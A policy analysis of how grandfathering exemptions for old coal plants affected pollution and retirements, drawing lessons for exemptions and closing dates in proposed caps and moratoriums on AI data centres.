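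Levinson (1999) studied commercial printers and paint manufacturers and found that equipment was no older in states whose rules exempted existing plants than in states whose rules did not. This is good evidence that grandfathering does not always delay replacement, but weaker evidence about coal, where a scrubber is a large part of the price of a new plant. If controls added $1 to the cost of the new plant in the example, the exemption would delay replacement by one year, which a study of this kind could easily miss.

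Stavins's review concludes that such rules delay the replacement of durable equipment and so make pollution control more expensive, but that they increase pollution only in some cases. The clearest example is cars. US emission standards apply to new cars, which raises their price and keeps old cars on the road. Gruenspecht (1982) estimated that the 1981 standards cut new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. For the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 percent lower than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15 percent lower.

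Stavins expects new source bias to do more harm where equipment lasts longer. Cars wear out in a decade or two, but for longer-lived equipment the "short term" may be several decades. He also expects more harm where each new generation is much cleaner than the last. It is unclear how far this applies to AI campuses, whose chips age much faster than boilers. He reports a study by Becker and Henderson of several industries between 1963 and 1992, which found that grandfathering kept otherwise unprofitable organic chemical plants in business.

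### Heutel's simulation

The early studies compared places or periods with stricter and looser rules, but none could show what would have happened to the same power plants without an exemption. *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel 2010) addressed this by modeling the owner's decision and simulating it under different laws.

In the model, a boiler's owner decides each year whether to keep it, replace it with a coal boiler, or replace it with one that burns oil or gas. Replacing an exempt boiler forfeits the exemption. Every owner also chooses how much fuel to burn, and owners of coal boilers can add a scrubber or buy low-sulfur coal. Heutel represented the 1971 performance standard as a tax on emissions per unit of fuel that only the owners of regulated boilers pay. He then set the unknown quantities, such as the size of that tax and the cost of a new boiler,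 so that the simulated fleet resembled the real one from 1985 to 1994 in age, fuel and scrubber use.

In Heutel's model, ending the exemption in 1985 would have cut power plants' 1995 emissions by 60 percent. That is plausible because 87 percent of boilers were exempt in 1985, and much of the cut would come from cleaning up plants rather than closing them. Heutel also simulated a weaker standard for new boilers with the exemption kept in place. Owners built more new boilers, as the theory predicts, but emissions rose because the additional boilers burned coal, whereas owners had favoured oil and gas under the stricter standard.

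By Heutel's numbers, the exemption was much worse than equal treatment, but the strict standard for new plants was still better than a lax one. This result would not have appeared in a model where owners could choose only between an old coal boiler and a new one.

The estimate depends heavily on boilers between 16 and 25 years old, because only some in that age group were exempt. The exempt ones were less likely to close. But Heutel could not establish why boilers of the same age had different legal status, and acknowledged that some utilities may have bargained for exemptions. If the owners with the most to lose from regulation obtained the exemptions, the model overstates the rule's effect. The model also leaves out any improvement in pollution controls that a stricter law might have prompted, so it may understate what ending the exemption would have achieved.

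### Bialek and colleagues' boiler study

The most detailed estimates come from Bialek and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in the Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists in 2025. They focus on the rules that followed the 1977 amendments, so some boilers from the mid-1970s count as exempt in their study but as regulated in Heutel's data.

The 2022 draft uses federal records of 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017, of which 542 retired. Chimney monitors supplied running hours and emissions from 1995 onwards. No complete list of exempt boilers existed, so the researchers assigned each boiler's status based on its size, use and date. They also contacted state agencies and individual plants about boilers that opened between 1981 and 1988. They compiled every state's sulfur dioxide limits back to 1970, which earlier studies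 had left out. They dropped four states, including the large coal states of Ohio and Pennsylvania, because their rules were too hard to match to individual plants.

They then used regression to compare exempt and regulated boilers in the same state and year that were similar in age, size, ownership and the other pollution rules they faced. They also adjusted for the sulfur content of each plant's coal, which affects how much other regulations cost its owner. But the owner chooses the coal, and one who plans to close a plant soon will buy low-sulfur coal rather than a scrubber. The researchers therefore used the sulfur content of coal mined nearby, which the owner cannot choose, to predict the sulfur content of the coal the plant burned.

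In the published version, the exemption lowered an exempt boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. That implies a yearly chance of about 4 percent without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. The second figure fits the draft's raw data, in which about 1.5 percent of boilers retired each year. Over ten years, about a third of boilers would close at the higher rate and about 15 percent at the lower.

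The exemption also added about 1,150 running hours a year, or 48 days of continuous operation. Exempt boilers in the draft's data ran about 6,070 hours a year on average, so the exemption may have accounted for nearly a fifth of their running time.

According to the draft, the exemption had a weaker effect in states with strict sulfur dioxide limits of their own and in counties that did not meet the national air quality standard. That makes sense, since owners who must already clean up under state rules gain little from a federal exemption. The exempt plants' advantage stayed at around 1,000 running hours a year until about 2010. After that, as gas prices fell and EPA announced new rules, the advantage was no longer detectable.

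The draft did not fully explain the running-cost advantage. Scrubbers use electricity that the plant could otherwise sell, but after adjusting for age and size, exempt boilers delivered only a fraction of a percentage point more of their output to the grid, far too little to explain hundreds of additional operating hours. The chemicals, maintenance and extra fuel that a scrubber requires presumably account for more of the advantage.

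### How far to trust the estimates

In the draft's unadjusted data, exempt boilers ran about 1,000 fewer hours a year than regulated ones, and 51 percent of them had retired, compared with 14 percent of regulated boilers. This is expected because the exempt boilers were much older, averaging 37 years compared with 12. They were also half the size. The exemption appears to prolong a boiler's life only after the regression adjusts for age, so that finding depends on how good the adjustment is.

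As a reasonable check on the running-hours result, the draft repeated the analysis using only boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, which makes the two groups more alike. For a small boiler in a clean-air area with no other sulfur limits, the estimated effect fell from about 2,500 extra hours to about 1,100, which is still substantial. The effect on emissions per hour was no longer distinguishable from zero. Bialek and colleagues suggest that mistakes in classifying boilers matter more in the narrower sample and may blur the results.

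The draft could not repeat this check for retirement, since too few boilers of those ages had closed. Only 192 of the boilers it compared were regulated from the start, and a 14 percent retirement rate implies about 27 retirements. Few of those 192 boilers were near 40 years old, so the regression has to extrapolate from much younger ones to estimate how often a 40-year-old boiler would retire without the exemption. Bialek and colleagues argue that the likely error makes their estimate too low, because newer boilers have better technology and should last longer anyway. The point about technology is fair, but it doesn't show that the extrapolation is right, so the retirement figure is less reliable than the figure for running hours.

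Some boilers lost their exemptions, which also complicates the comparison. A major upgrade may end a boiler's exemption, and owners upgrade the boilers they expect to keep, so comparing boilers by their current status would be misleading. The study instead classifies each boiler by its status at the start, so its results describe the effect of starting out exempt. The effect of staying exempt was probably larger, because investigations led to settlements that ended the exemption for 275 boilers between 1999 and 2015.

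Manipulation of the September 1978 cut-off is less of a worry, given how long coal plants take to plan.

### From $65 billion to $2.5 billion

The study's 2022 draft circulated widely, but its most quotable number does not appear in the published article, so it matters which version a reader consults.

| Estimated effect of the exemption | 2022 draft | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly chance of retirement | 1.5 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |
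| Extra running hours a year | 787 | About 1,150 |
| Damage from extra sulfur dioxide | $65 billion in 1998, just over $10 billion in 2017 | Up to $2.5 billion a year |

The estimated effects on retirement and running hours grew, so they cannot explain why the estimated damage fell by a factor of 26. The change must come from the number of tons attributed to the exemption, the damage per ton, or the years covered. The draft attributed about 1.5 million tons to the exemption in 1998, which works out to $43,000 of damage per ton. At that rate, the later estimate of $2.5 billion corresponds to fewer than 60,000 tons.

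The draft valued every ton at the harm done by one additional ton. As stated in the draft, this method tends to overstate the total when the tons make up a large share of national emissions. That probably explains some of the fall, but hardly all of it.

The published figure of $2.5 billion a year is the one to use, but it doesn't cover the full cost of the exemption. Bialek and colleagues call it conservative, and it includes only sulfur dioxide. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at around $10 million, so the figure is equivalent to about 250 deaths a year. EPA projected that its cross-state rule would prevent 13,000 to 34,000 deaths a year, but that rule also applied to nitrogen oxides and to plants that were never exempt.

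Synapse estimated that the exemption saved owners $9 billion a year, so whether it did more harm than good, in cost-benefit terms, depends on the size of the damage. The damage estimate was $2.5 billion in one version of the study and $65 billion in another, a 26-fold difference. The savings would exceed the lower figure but fall far short of the higher one. This comparison is rough because Synapse counted the cost of controlling two pollutants at every coal plant in the country.

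### Other reasons old boilers survived

More than 40 percent of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still running in 2018, when they were at least 41 years old. Bialek and colleagues calculated that share by combining federal boiler records with a list of boiler ages from a Missouri utility case. Other factors besides the exemption also kept those boilers open.

Fuel prices could also explain why exempt plants ran longer. While natural gas was expensive, a gas plant was a poor replacement for an old coal plant, whatever the law required of new coal plants. The draft adjusts for the price of gas relative to coal, and it compares boilers within the same year, which removes anything that affected all of them equally. Even so, the effect on running hours disappeared after 2010, which suggests that the advantage the exemption gave old coal boilers over new ones was worth much less once gas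 became cheap.

For most of this period, state commissions set many utilities' prices and generally let them recover the cost of pollution controls from customers. Stavins points out that such a utility has less reason to avoid the cost of a scrubber, so the bias should be weaker under price regulation and grow as states deregulate. In the draft, the exemption cut the yearly chance of retirement for small boilers with no other sulfur limits by 4.3 percentage points at investor-owned utilities, but by 2.2 points when the sample also included public and cooperative owners. Public owners may care less about cost, or the researchers may have misclassified more of the public owners' boilers.

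Either slow or fast growth in electricity demand could keep an old plant open. A utility with flat demand has little reason to build a new plant and may keep the old one by default, while a utility with fast-growing demand needs every plant it has. The draft adjusts for demand growth in each state, and its main results hardly change.

None of these alternatives explains why exempt boilers should behave differently from regulated ones of the same age, but a cause that specifically favours old sites could. An old plant already has its land, rail link and grid connection, and its neighbours are used to it, while a new coal plant may face years of local opposition. The draft has no direct measure of this. Evidence from abroad helps a little. Coysh and colleagues (2020), whom the draft cites, found that power plants retire later in countries whose rules treat old and new plants more differently.

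A rough calculation suggests that, if the published estimate is right, the exemption accounts for about half of the 1977 boilers that survived until 2018. If 1.6 percent of the boilers had retired every year, 52 percent would have lasted until then. At 4 percent a year, 19 percent would have. The true share was a little over 40 percent. Real retirement rates were not constant, and the published estimate could be well off. But even at the higher rate, nearly a fifth of the boilers would have lasted more than a decade beyond the 30 years Congress forecast.

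## How an exemption ends: closing dates, hour budgets and fleet-wide limits

An owner who never modified an old plant could in principle keep its exemption forever. Governments have four main ways to end such an exemption without waiting for a modification.

| Method | Example | What the owner of an old plant had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide limit | US Acid Rain Program, from 1995 | Hold an allowance for every ton emitted |
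| Later rule with no exemption | US mercury standards, from 2015 | Install controls or close |
| Hour budget | EU Large Combustion Plant Directive, 2008–2015 | Meet new limits, or run at most 20,000 more hours and close |
| Closing date | Amortisation in US zoning law | Stop the old use by a set date |

### One limit for old and new plants

In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which put old and new power plants under a single national limit on sulfur dioxide. Old plants kept their exemption from the performance standards and NSR, but their owners now needed an allowance for every ton the plants emitted. The government issued a fixed number of allowances each year, nearly all of them free to existing plants. Owners who were short could buy more, burn cleaner coal, install scrubbers or run their plants less, and those with spare allowances could sell or save them. Owners could trade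 allowances nationwide, whereas a plantwide limit lets them shift emissions only within one site.

The SO2 trading program started with the 263 dirtiest coal units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units and allowed them a combined 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half of what power plants had emitted in 1980 (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012). Monitors measured emissions continuously, and owners were fined $2,000 for each ton they emitted without an allowance. Chan, Stavins and colleagues stress in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (2012) that the penalty was automatic and far higher than the expected cost of complying. Almost every owner complied, whereas under New Source Review (NSR) EPA alleged violations at more than half of the units it investigated.

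Power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal generation rose by a quarter. Emissions reached the 8.95 million target in 2007, after owners had used many of their saved allowances, and fell to 5.1 million in 2010. In 1990, EPA predicted that the cuts would cost $6.1 billion, but two estimates from 1998 put the cost at $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion. Some of this was luck, because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to haul low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emission cuts to deregulation.

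Free allowances did not become a reward for keeping old plants open, because each unit's allocation depended on the fuel it had burned between 1985 and 1987, and the owner kept receiving allowances after the unit retired, as Bialek and colleagues point out. eCFR's *Retired units exemption* forbids a retired unit to emit anything but still allocates allowances to its owners.

Suppose an old plant emits 10,000 tons a year and receives 8,000 allowances, which sell for $200 each. The owner must buy 2,000 more for $400,000 to run the plant, but can sell all 8,000 for $1.6 million if it closes. Running the plant therefore costs $2 million more than closing it, the full market price of allowances for its 10,000 tons. If closure forfeited the allowances, the difference would be only $400,000, and the free allocation would in effect pay the owner $1.6 million a year to keep the plant open.

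Stavins argues in *Regulating By Vintage* that emissions trading gives owners the right incentives to retire old plants, no matter how the government first distributes the allowances. That holds only if owners keep their allowances after closing a plant, so a legislature copying the program would need to include that rule.

The program made old plants cleaner but closed few of them. In the first phase, about half of the 263 units complied mainly by switching to lower-sulfur coal or blending it in, a tenth installed scrubbers, and only 3 percent retired. Allowance prices were too low to cancel the exempt plants' advantage. In Bialek and colleagues' 2022 draft, exempt boilers emitted 0.68 pounds more sulfur dioxide per million Btu than regulated ones, or about 7 pounds more per megawatt-hour. An allowance sold for $273 in EPA's 2004 auction, so the extra pollution cost less than $1 per megawatt-hour.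 Federal estimates put the cost of running a scrubber at $1.30 to $3.30 per megawatt-hour for a 100-megawatt boiler that used it 6,000 hours a year. This difference in cost helps explain why exempt boilers still ran longer than regulated ones until about 2010.

Congress had also fixed the sulfur dioxide limit in the statute and given EPA no power to tighten it. As evidence grew that fine particles from sulfur dioxide were killing people, EPA tried in 2005 to reduce emissions further by making owners in many eastern states surrender extra allowances for each ton. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The replacement rule restricted trading between states, and by the 2012 auction, when other regulations were forcing the cuts, an allowance cost 56 cents.

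A fleet-wide limit with tradable allowances could restrain total AI computing, but it would be a poor substitute for a facility cap. The owner of the largest campus could buy allowances from smaller ones and keep growing. Such a limit would not help legislators who want to restrict how much computing one site can devote to a single training run.

### Power plants outside the fleet

A fleet-wide limit also depends on which plants it covers. In July, EPA (2026) announced guidance that the Acid Rain Program does not apply to "islanded" power plants, which have no connection to the public grid. EPA reads the law as covering plants that sell electricity or have to report to the Department of Energy as generating units, and it concluded that islanded plants do neither. If the owner later connects the plant to the grid, the program may apply.

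The guidance is aimed at AI, and its only example is a planned gas plant of about 500 megawatts that would supply only a neighbouring data centre. Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the Natural Resources Defense Council, asked EPA to withdraw the guidance. The letter argues that EPA took a narrow definition of "electric utility" from a 1990 government form. According to the letter, the program's rules use that form only to define "generator", and they define a utility more broadly, as anyone who sells electricity. EPA's example makes its position harder to defend, because a third party would own the data centre, and a plant that supplies a third party normally sells it the electricity.

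The direct effect on sulfur dioxide is probably small, because natural gas contains very little sulfur and the national limit has not constrained owners for years. Islanded plants remain subject to NSR, the performance standards and the rules on hazardous pollutants, as WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) explains. The firm adds that a later administration could reverse the guidance fairly easily, because EPA issued it without the public comment that a formal rule requires.

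But plants can escape those other rules too. WilmerHale describes a dispute over two data centre campuses in San Antonio with two gas plants and 151 backup diesel generators between them. Environmental groups gave notice in July that they would sue, alleging that the developers had split the equipment among several minor permits to avoid full NSR.

Lawmakers in 1990 had little reason to plan for large power plants that served one customer and were not connected to the grid. A limit on AI computing could fail in the same way. For example, if it covered only campuses that sell computing to outside customers, it would miss a developer training models on its own chips.

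### A later rule with no exemption

Congress can also leave an exemption in place and have regulators write a separate rule that covers every plant. The 1990 amendments allowed this for mercury, arsenic and other hazardous pollutants, though EPA first had to study whether power plants needed regulating. EPA issued a mercury trading programme in 2005, but the D.C. Circuit struck it down in 2008. The Mercury and Air Toxics Standards followed in 2012 and gave existing plants until 2015 to comply, and regulators granted many an extra year. An old coal plant therefore had about 25 years between the statute and the deadline, roughly two of the 12-year life cycles researchers assume for a data centre.

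Owners retired about 14 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2015, the year the standards took effect. Natural gas had become very cheap by then, so the rule may not have been the main cause. In *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors*, Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock (2018) studied the 37 percent fall in US coal production between 2008 and 2016. They attribute 92 percent of the fall to the price of gas relative to coal and 6 percent to environmental regulations, mainly the mercury standards and the cross-state rule.

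Those shares describe tons of coal mined, not plants closed. A small old plant that rarely ran would add little to coal production but still count as a full closure, and such plants had the least reason to pay for new controls. The standards may therefore explain more than 6 percent of the closures. But Coglianese and colleagues cite a 2017 Department of Energy report that also named cheap gas as the biggest cause of coal plant retirements, though without quantifying its effect.

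Owners also doubted that the government would enforce the standards. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) estimates how likely owners thought enforcement was. It covers only merchant generators, which sell power at market prices instead of rates set by a state. It compares closures in states whose own mercury rules faced little legal threat with closures in states where only the federal rule applied. It estimates that owners were certain of enforcement in 2012, put the chance at 43 percent in 2014 while lawsuits were under way, and were almost certain again in 2015, the year the Supreme Court told EPA to justify the rule better but left it in force.

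Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that doubt about whether a rule would survive in court led some plants to close. Suppose a plant will earn $50 million over its remaining life and faces a 50 percent chance of having to install $200 million of controls. The expected cost is $100 million, so an owner who must decide now will close it. If the courts ruled first, the owner would close it only if the rule survived, so it would have a 50 percent chance of staying open. Doubt has the opposite effect on a plant that will earn $150 million, which its owner keeps open while the rule is in doubt but would close if the rule were certain.

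Many coal plants were close to unprofitable by then and resembled the $50 million plant. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that settling the matter in 2012 would have raised generators' profits by $1.39 billion but led to 53 million more pounds of sulfur dioxide over 30 years, partly because fewer plants would have closed. This is a weak argument for vague rules, because owners of highly profitable plants would have waited, and the largest AI campuses are more likely to resemble those plants.

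The same study found that 15.5 percent fewer generators would have been operating in 2016 if they had faced no exit costs, for instance because the government paid to clean up their sites. Those cleanups would have cost the public a lot, and some of the money would have gone to plants that were going to close anyway.

### The mercury reprieves of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the Biden administration tightened the mercury standards. It lowered the limit on particles that carry toxic metals, required plants to monitor them continuously, and held plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, to the same mercury limit as other coal plants. The Clean Air Act lets a president exempt a plant from such standards for up to two years at a time if the technology to meet them is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. President Trump used this power in 2025 to exempt most of the affected plants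 until July 2029.

EPA then repealed the 2024 changes in February 2026, but kept the 2012 standards. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, reports EPA's estimate that power plants will emit 1,422 more pounds of mercury in 2030 as a result, an increase of 23 percent. EPA expects the industry to save $670 million in compliance costs between 2028 and 2037, but did not put a dollar value on the harm to health.

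The 2012 standards have lasted much better than the 2024 ones, probably mainly because owners had already paid to comply. An owner who has bought the equipment gains little from repeal and may not want competitors to avoid the same expense. The 2024 changes were still years from taking effect when the exemptions were granted. About 93 percent of the industry already met the stricter particle limit, so repealing it mainly helped the minority that had not invested. A short deadline would help a rule for existing AI campuses survive a change of government.

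### A budget of remaining hours

The European Union's Large Combustion Plant Directive, adopted in 2001, let the owners of old plants opt out of new limits on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust that would apply to those plants from 2008. To opt out, an owner had to declare in writing by mid-2004 that the plant would run for no more than 20,000 hours from the start of 2008 and would close by the end of 2015.

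Spread over eight years, the budget came to 2,500 hours a year, or 29 percent of the time. A plant running continuously would use up the budget in 2.3 years. The invented boiler from earlier emits 5,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide an hour and runs for 6,000 hours a year. Between 2008 and 2015, it would emit 120,000 tons under a closing date alone, but could emit at most 50,000 tons under the hour budget.

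Owners could decide when to use their hours. In Britain, the Kingsnorth coal plant closed in December 2012, and Cockenzie and Didcot A in March 2013, all having used up their hours almost three years before the deadline. Coal was cheap compared with gas in 2012, and a new British tax on the carbon in power stations' fuel began in April 2013, so owners had good reason to run the plants hard before then. The budget limited total pollution but let owners concentrate it in a few years. The EU's next directive used the same method, offering old plants 17,500 hours between 2016 and 2023.

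An hour budget is easier to enforce than the modification rule because a regulator can count operating hours without deciding whether a repair was routine. An owner who signed the declaration can hardly claim to be surprised by the limit. The budget also removes much of the motive for expensive life extension, since a rebuilt boiler gets no more hours than a worn-out one.

But an hour budget still works only if the government is willing to turn the plant off. A treaty that extends EU energy law to neighbouring countries gave old plants in the western Balkans a similar budget of 20,000 hours from 2018. Pljevlja, Montenegro's only coal plant, had used up its hours by 2021 but kept running. The country relied on it for much of its electricity and had no replacement ready.

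An AI campus would need a far tighter hour budget. Pollution does its damage gradually, so fewer hours mean proportionally less harm, but a single training run could produce the model that a facility cap was supposed to prevent. A campus with a million H100-equivalents running at peak speed for 20,000 hours could perform about 7 × 10^28 operations, some 70,000 times the 10^24-operation threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit a training run. New chips would raise the total further. Setting the budget in operations instead of hours would stop the owner from gaining by upgrading, though legislators might still need to restrict how the campus uses its remaining operations.

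### A closing date fixed in advance

American cities faced the problem of grandfathering long before Congress did. When a city rezones an area as residential, it usually lets a petrol station already there stay as a "nonconforming use". Following a model law from the 1920s, many cities restricted owners' right to improve or rebuild such properties and waited for them to disappear. Many survived, as Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018) explain in *Prospective Grandfathering*, because the zoning law also kept out competitors. The only petrol station in the neighbourhood became more valuable, much as exempt coal plants did.

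Some cities therefore turned to amortisation, which lets the old use continue for a fixed period and then requires it to stop, without compensation. In the cases that Serkin and Vandenbergh cite, one ordinance gave billboards 30 days, while sex shops and similar businesses got one year in Spokane, five in Broward County and eight in Charlotte. The more an owner has invested, the longer the period generally has to be.

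The legal difficulty is the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. A regulation can count as a taking if it destroys too much of a property's value or upsets the owner's reasonable expectations. Most courts accept amortisation, some because they treat the extra years as a form of compensation and others because they reason that a distant loss does little damage to a property's present value. Courts in Missouri and Pennsylvania have rejected amortisation. The Missouri court reasoned that if closing a business today would be a taking, so is closing it later.

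Serkin and Vandenbergh propose setting an end date for a use before there is reason to prohibit it. Their example is gas-fired power plants, which they regard as useful replacements for coal but incompatible with climate targets after about 2050. A government would announce now that these plants must close or meet strict carbon limits by then, and would write the date into permits and property records. Anyone who built a plant afterwards would know how long they had to earn back the money. Since a plant built in 2049 would have almost no time to do so, construction would have to stop well before the closing date.

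The proposal relies partly on discounting. A loss L that falls t years from now has a present value of L/(1 + r)^t, where r is the interest rate. At 6 percent, a $1 billion loss in 30 years has a present value of about $170 million, which Serkin and Vandenbergh think is too small a share to count as a taking. Owners generally have six years to bring a takings claim, and they argue that this period would start when the law passed, so it would be too late to sue by the time the loss was near.

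This argument is weaker over short periods. At the same interest rate, a $1 billion loss in five years is still worth about $750 million today. A short notice period for an AI campus would need a different argument, such as how quickly its chips lose value.

### Who can postpone the date

Serkin and Vandenbergh's proposal deals with lawsuits better than with political pressure. A closing date stops owners from claiming surprise, but a later legislature can still change the date. Serkin and Vandenbergh acknowledge that Congress postponed its deadlines for phasing out incandescent light bulbs and switching to digital television when industry resisted, though both changes eventually happened.

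The coal plants due to close in 2025 were a harder test of closing dates. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a power plant to run during an emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay available, then renewed the order in August and November. The orders kept open a plant that its owner had chosen to close.

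The Centralia plant in Washington State had much firmer closing dates. In 2011 the state and the owner agreed that one of its two coal units would close in 2020 and the other by the end of 2025, and the state wrote those dates into law. The first unit closed on time. In December 2025, about two weeks before the second deadline, the Department of Energy ordered the remaining unit to stay available, even though state law required it to close and its owner was willing to close it.

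EPA has also opposed closing dates that states set through their air quality plans. The regional haze programme, which protects visibility in national parks, lets states require old plants to cut their emissions. In February 2026 EPA said it would no longer support using the programme to force power plants to close, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *EPA Issues Guidance Update on Regional Haze Plans for States* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement. EPA cited the reliability of the electricity grid.

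A government that came to see AI computing as essential to national security could make the same argument for an exempt campus. A cap's drafters could make a reprieve harder to grant by requiring a legislative vote, or by writing the closing date into a treaty whose other parties would object. They could also require the owner to remove equipment in stages before the final date. The Department of Energy could keep the Campbell and Centralia plants available only because their owners had not yet dismantled the boilers.

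## Which AI campuses would count as existing

A law must define who gets an exemption before it can end one. A coal boiler was exempt if its owner had begun continuous construction, or signed a contract for it, by the cut-off date. No facility cap has an equivalent test for AI campuses, but lawmakers have drawn similar lines in other restrictions on data centres and AI. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a count in August 2026 of more than 530 local laws banning or restricting data centres. The texts below differ mainly in how far along a project must be to be exempt from the new rule.

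### The federal moratorium bill

The strictest text is the moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026. Under the U.S. Senate version, "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centres may not "commence or proceed" until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and energy costs and expressly ends the moratorium. The word "proceed" matters most to owners because it would stop work on half-finished buildings, even if they had a permit, a signed contract or a billion dollars already spent on them. Sites already running could keep running as they are.

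The bill treats all the buildings and equipment on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" as one data centre if the same company owns, operates or controls them. A site that develops or runs AI models at scale counts whatever its size. Other sites count if they exceed 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts.

Adding sites together makes it harder for developers to stay under a threshold by splitting a project. Developers do work close to thresholds. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes an air permit that limits a Texas data centre project to 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just below the 50 tons at which stricter rules begin.

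The bill doesn't define "otherwise connected", and on a broad reading a fibre link could make two campuses in different states count as one. That would change little under a moratorium that stops work everywhere. Under a facility cap, merging two sites might push them over the cap together, but it might also let the owner of an exempt campus claim that a new building nearby is part of that campus.

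The bill does not define "upgrading" either. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, and her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) described a ban on the "expansion" of existing data centres, which is narrower. Putting faster chips into the same racks would ordinarily be called an upgrade, but it does not expand the data centre. The quarterly government reports that the bill requires might not settle such disputes, because they must cover each site's energy, water, noise and wages but need not cover the number or model of its chips.

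### New York's two cut-offs

On 14 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) describes as the first in the country. The order tells the state's environment department to set aside applications to build or expand data centres of 50 megawatts or more while another agency studies their effects. Applications that the department had already found complete can go ahead. The order does not apply to local permits or to data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. In her press release the governor promised a pause of up to one year, but the order sets no deadline (Phillips Lytle, 2026).

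New York's legislature passed a bill, A11560, on 4 June, which was still awaiting the governor's decision in late July. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares the bill with the executive order. The bill would exempt projects that had commenced construction by the day it took effect, as well as renewals and modifications of existing approvals. Depending on how officials interpret "modifications", an owner might be able to enlarge a site by amending an old permit.

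A project with a complete application but no foundations meets the order's test but not the bill's. A project that has broken ground under local permits but still needs a state permit meets the bill's test but not the order's.

A complete application is only one that contains what reviewers need. The state can still refuse the permit, and the owner may have spent little beyond consultants' fees. But a developer can't easily fake completeness, because the regulator decides when an application is complete and records the date. The order also took effect on the day Hochul signed it, which left no time to hurry an application through. The bill does less to prevent a rush because anyone could start building before it took effect, although the order now prevents much of this by holding up the state permits that many large projects need.

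A site exempt from a construction ban can still be subject to other rules. Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, reports that A11560 would require large data centres to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and that it could affect existing sites.

### The paper mill in Jay, Maine

Maine nearly adopted a moratorium before New York did. Its bill, L.D. 307, would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). It failed because of one planned project, the $550 million conversion of a closed paper mill in Jay. The Maine Monitor reported that work was due to begin in July and that the developer, Tony McDonald, expected a moratorium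 to end the project.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. In her veto message, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the Jay project, which was under contract and had received several permits (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). Five days later the House voted 72 to 65 on overriding the veto, far short of the two-thirds required (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

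By mid-June the data centre's planned operator had pulled out. Connecticut Public's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026) quoted a statement that the project was on hold. In July, O'Connor's *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (2026) reported emails showing that the developer had asked for local letters of support to help Mills justify the veto.

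The developer revived the project in November. *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026) reported new permit applications on the 9th, which the trade directory Baxtel lists as an amended site permit and an air emissions licence. A day later, the governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, objected to Jay becoming a "testing ground" (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects* reported that the developer would hold an open house on 10 December. Seven months after the veto, L.D. 307 had failed and Jay still had no data centre.

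Jay would not have counted as an existing facility under most reasonable tests. Nobody had started the conversion, and the November filings suggest that the permits it held in April were not enough. The legislature had good reason not to exempt it, but the whole moratorium failed as a result. An exemption conditional on work beginning in July as planned might have saved the bill, and it would have lapsed soon after the operator left.

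### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the EU AI Act also distinguishes existing from new, though it applies to AI systems rather than the buildings they run in. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties if it was on the market or in use before those duties began. It loses that exemption if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, get a delay instead of an exemption, and those on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

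The original cut-off for exempting high-risk systems under the EU AI Act was 2 August 2026. In July the National Law Review reported that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The European Commission had proposed tying the cut-off to the start of the duties. If the cut-off moves with the duties, companies get another 16 to 24 months to put exempt systems on the market. Lawmakers who postpone a facility cap should set the cut-off for exemptions separately from the cap's start date, or each postponement will exempt more campuses.

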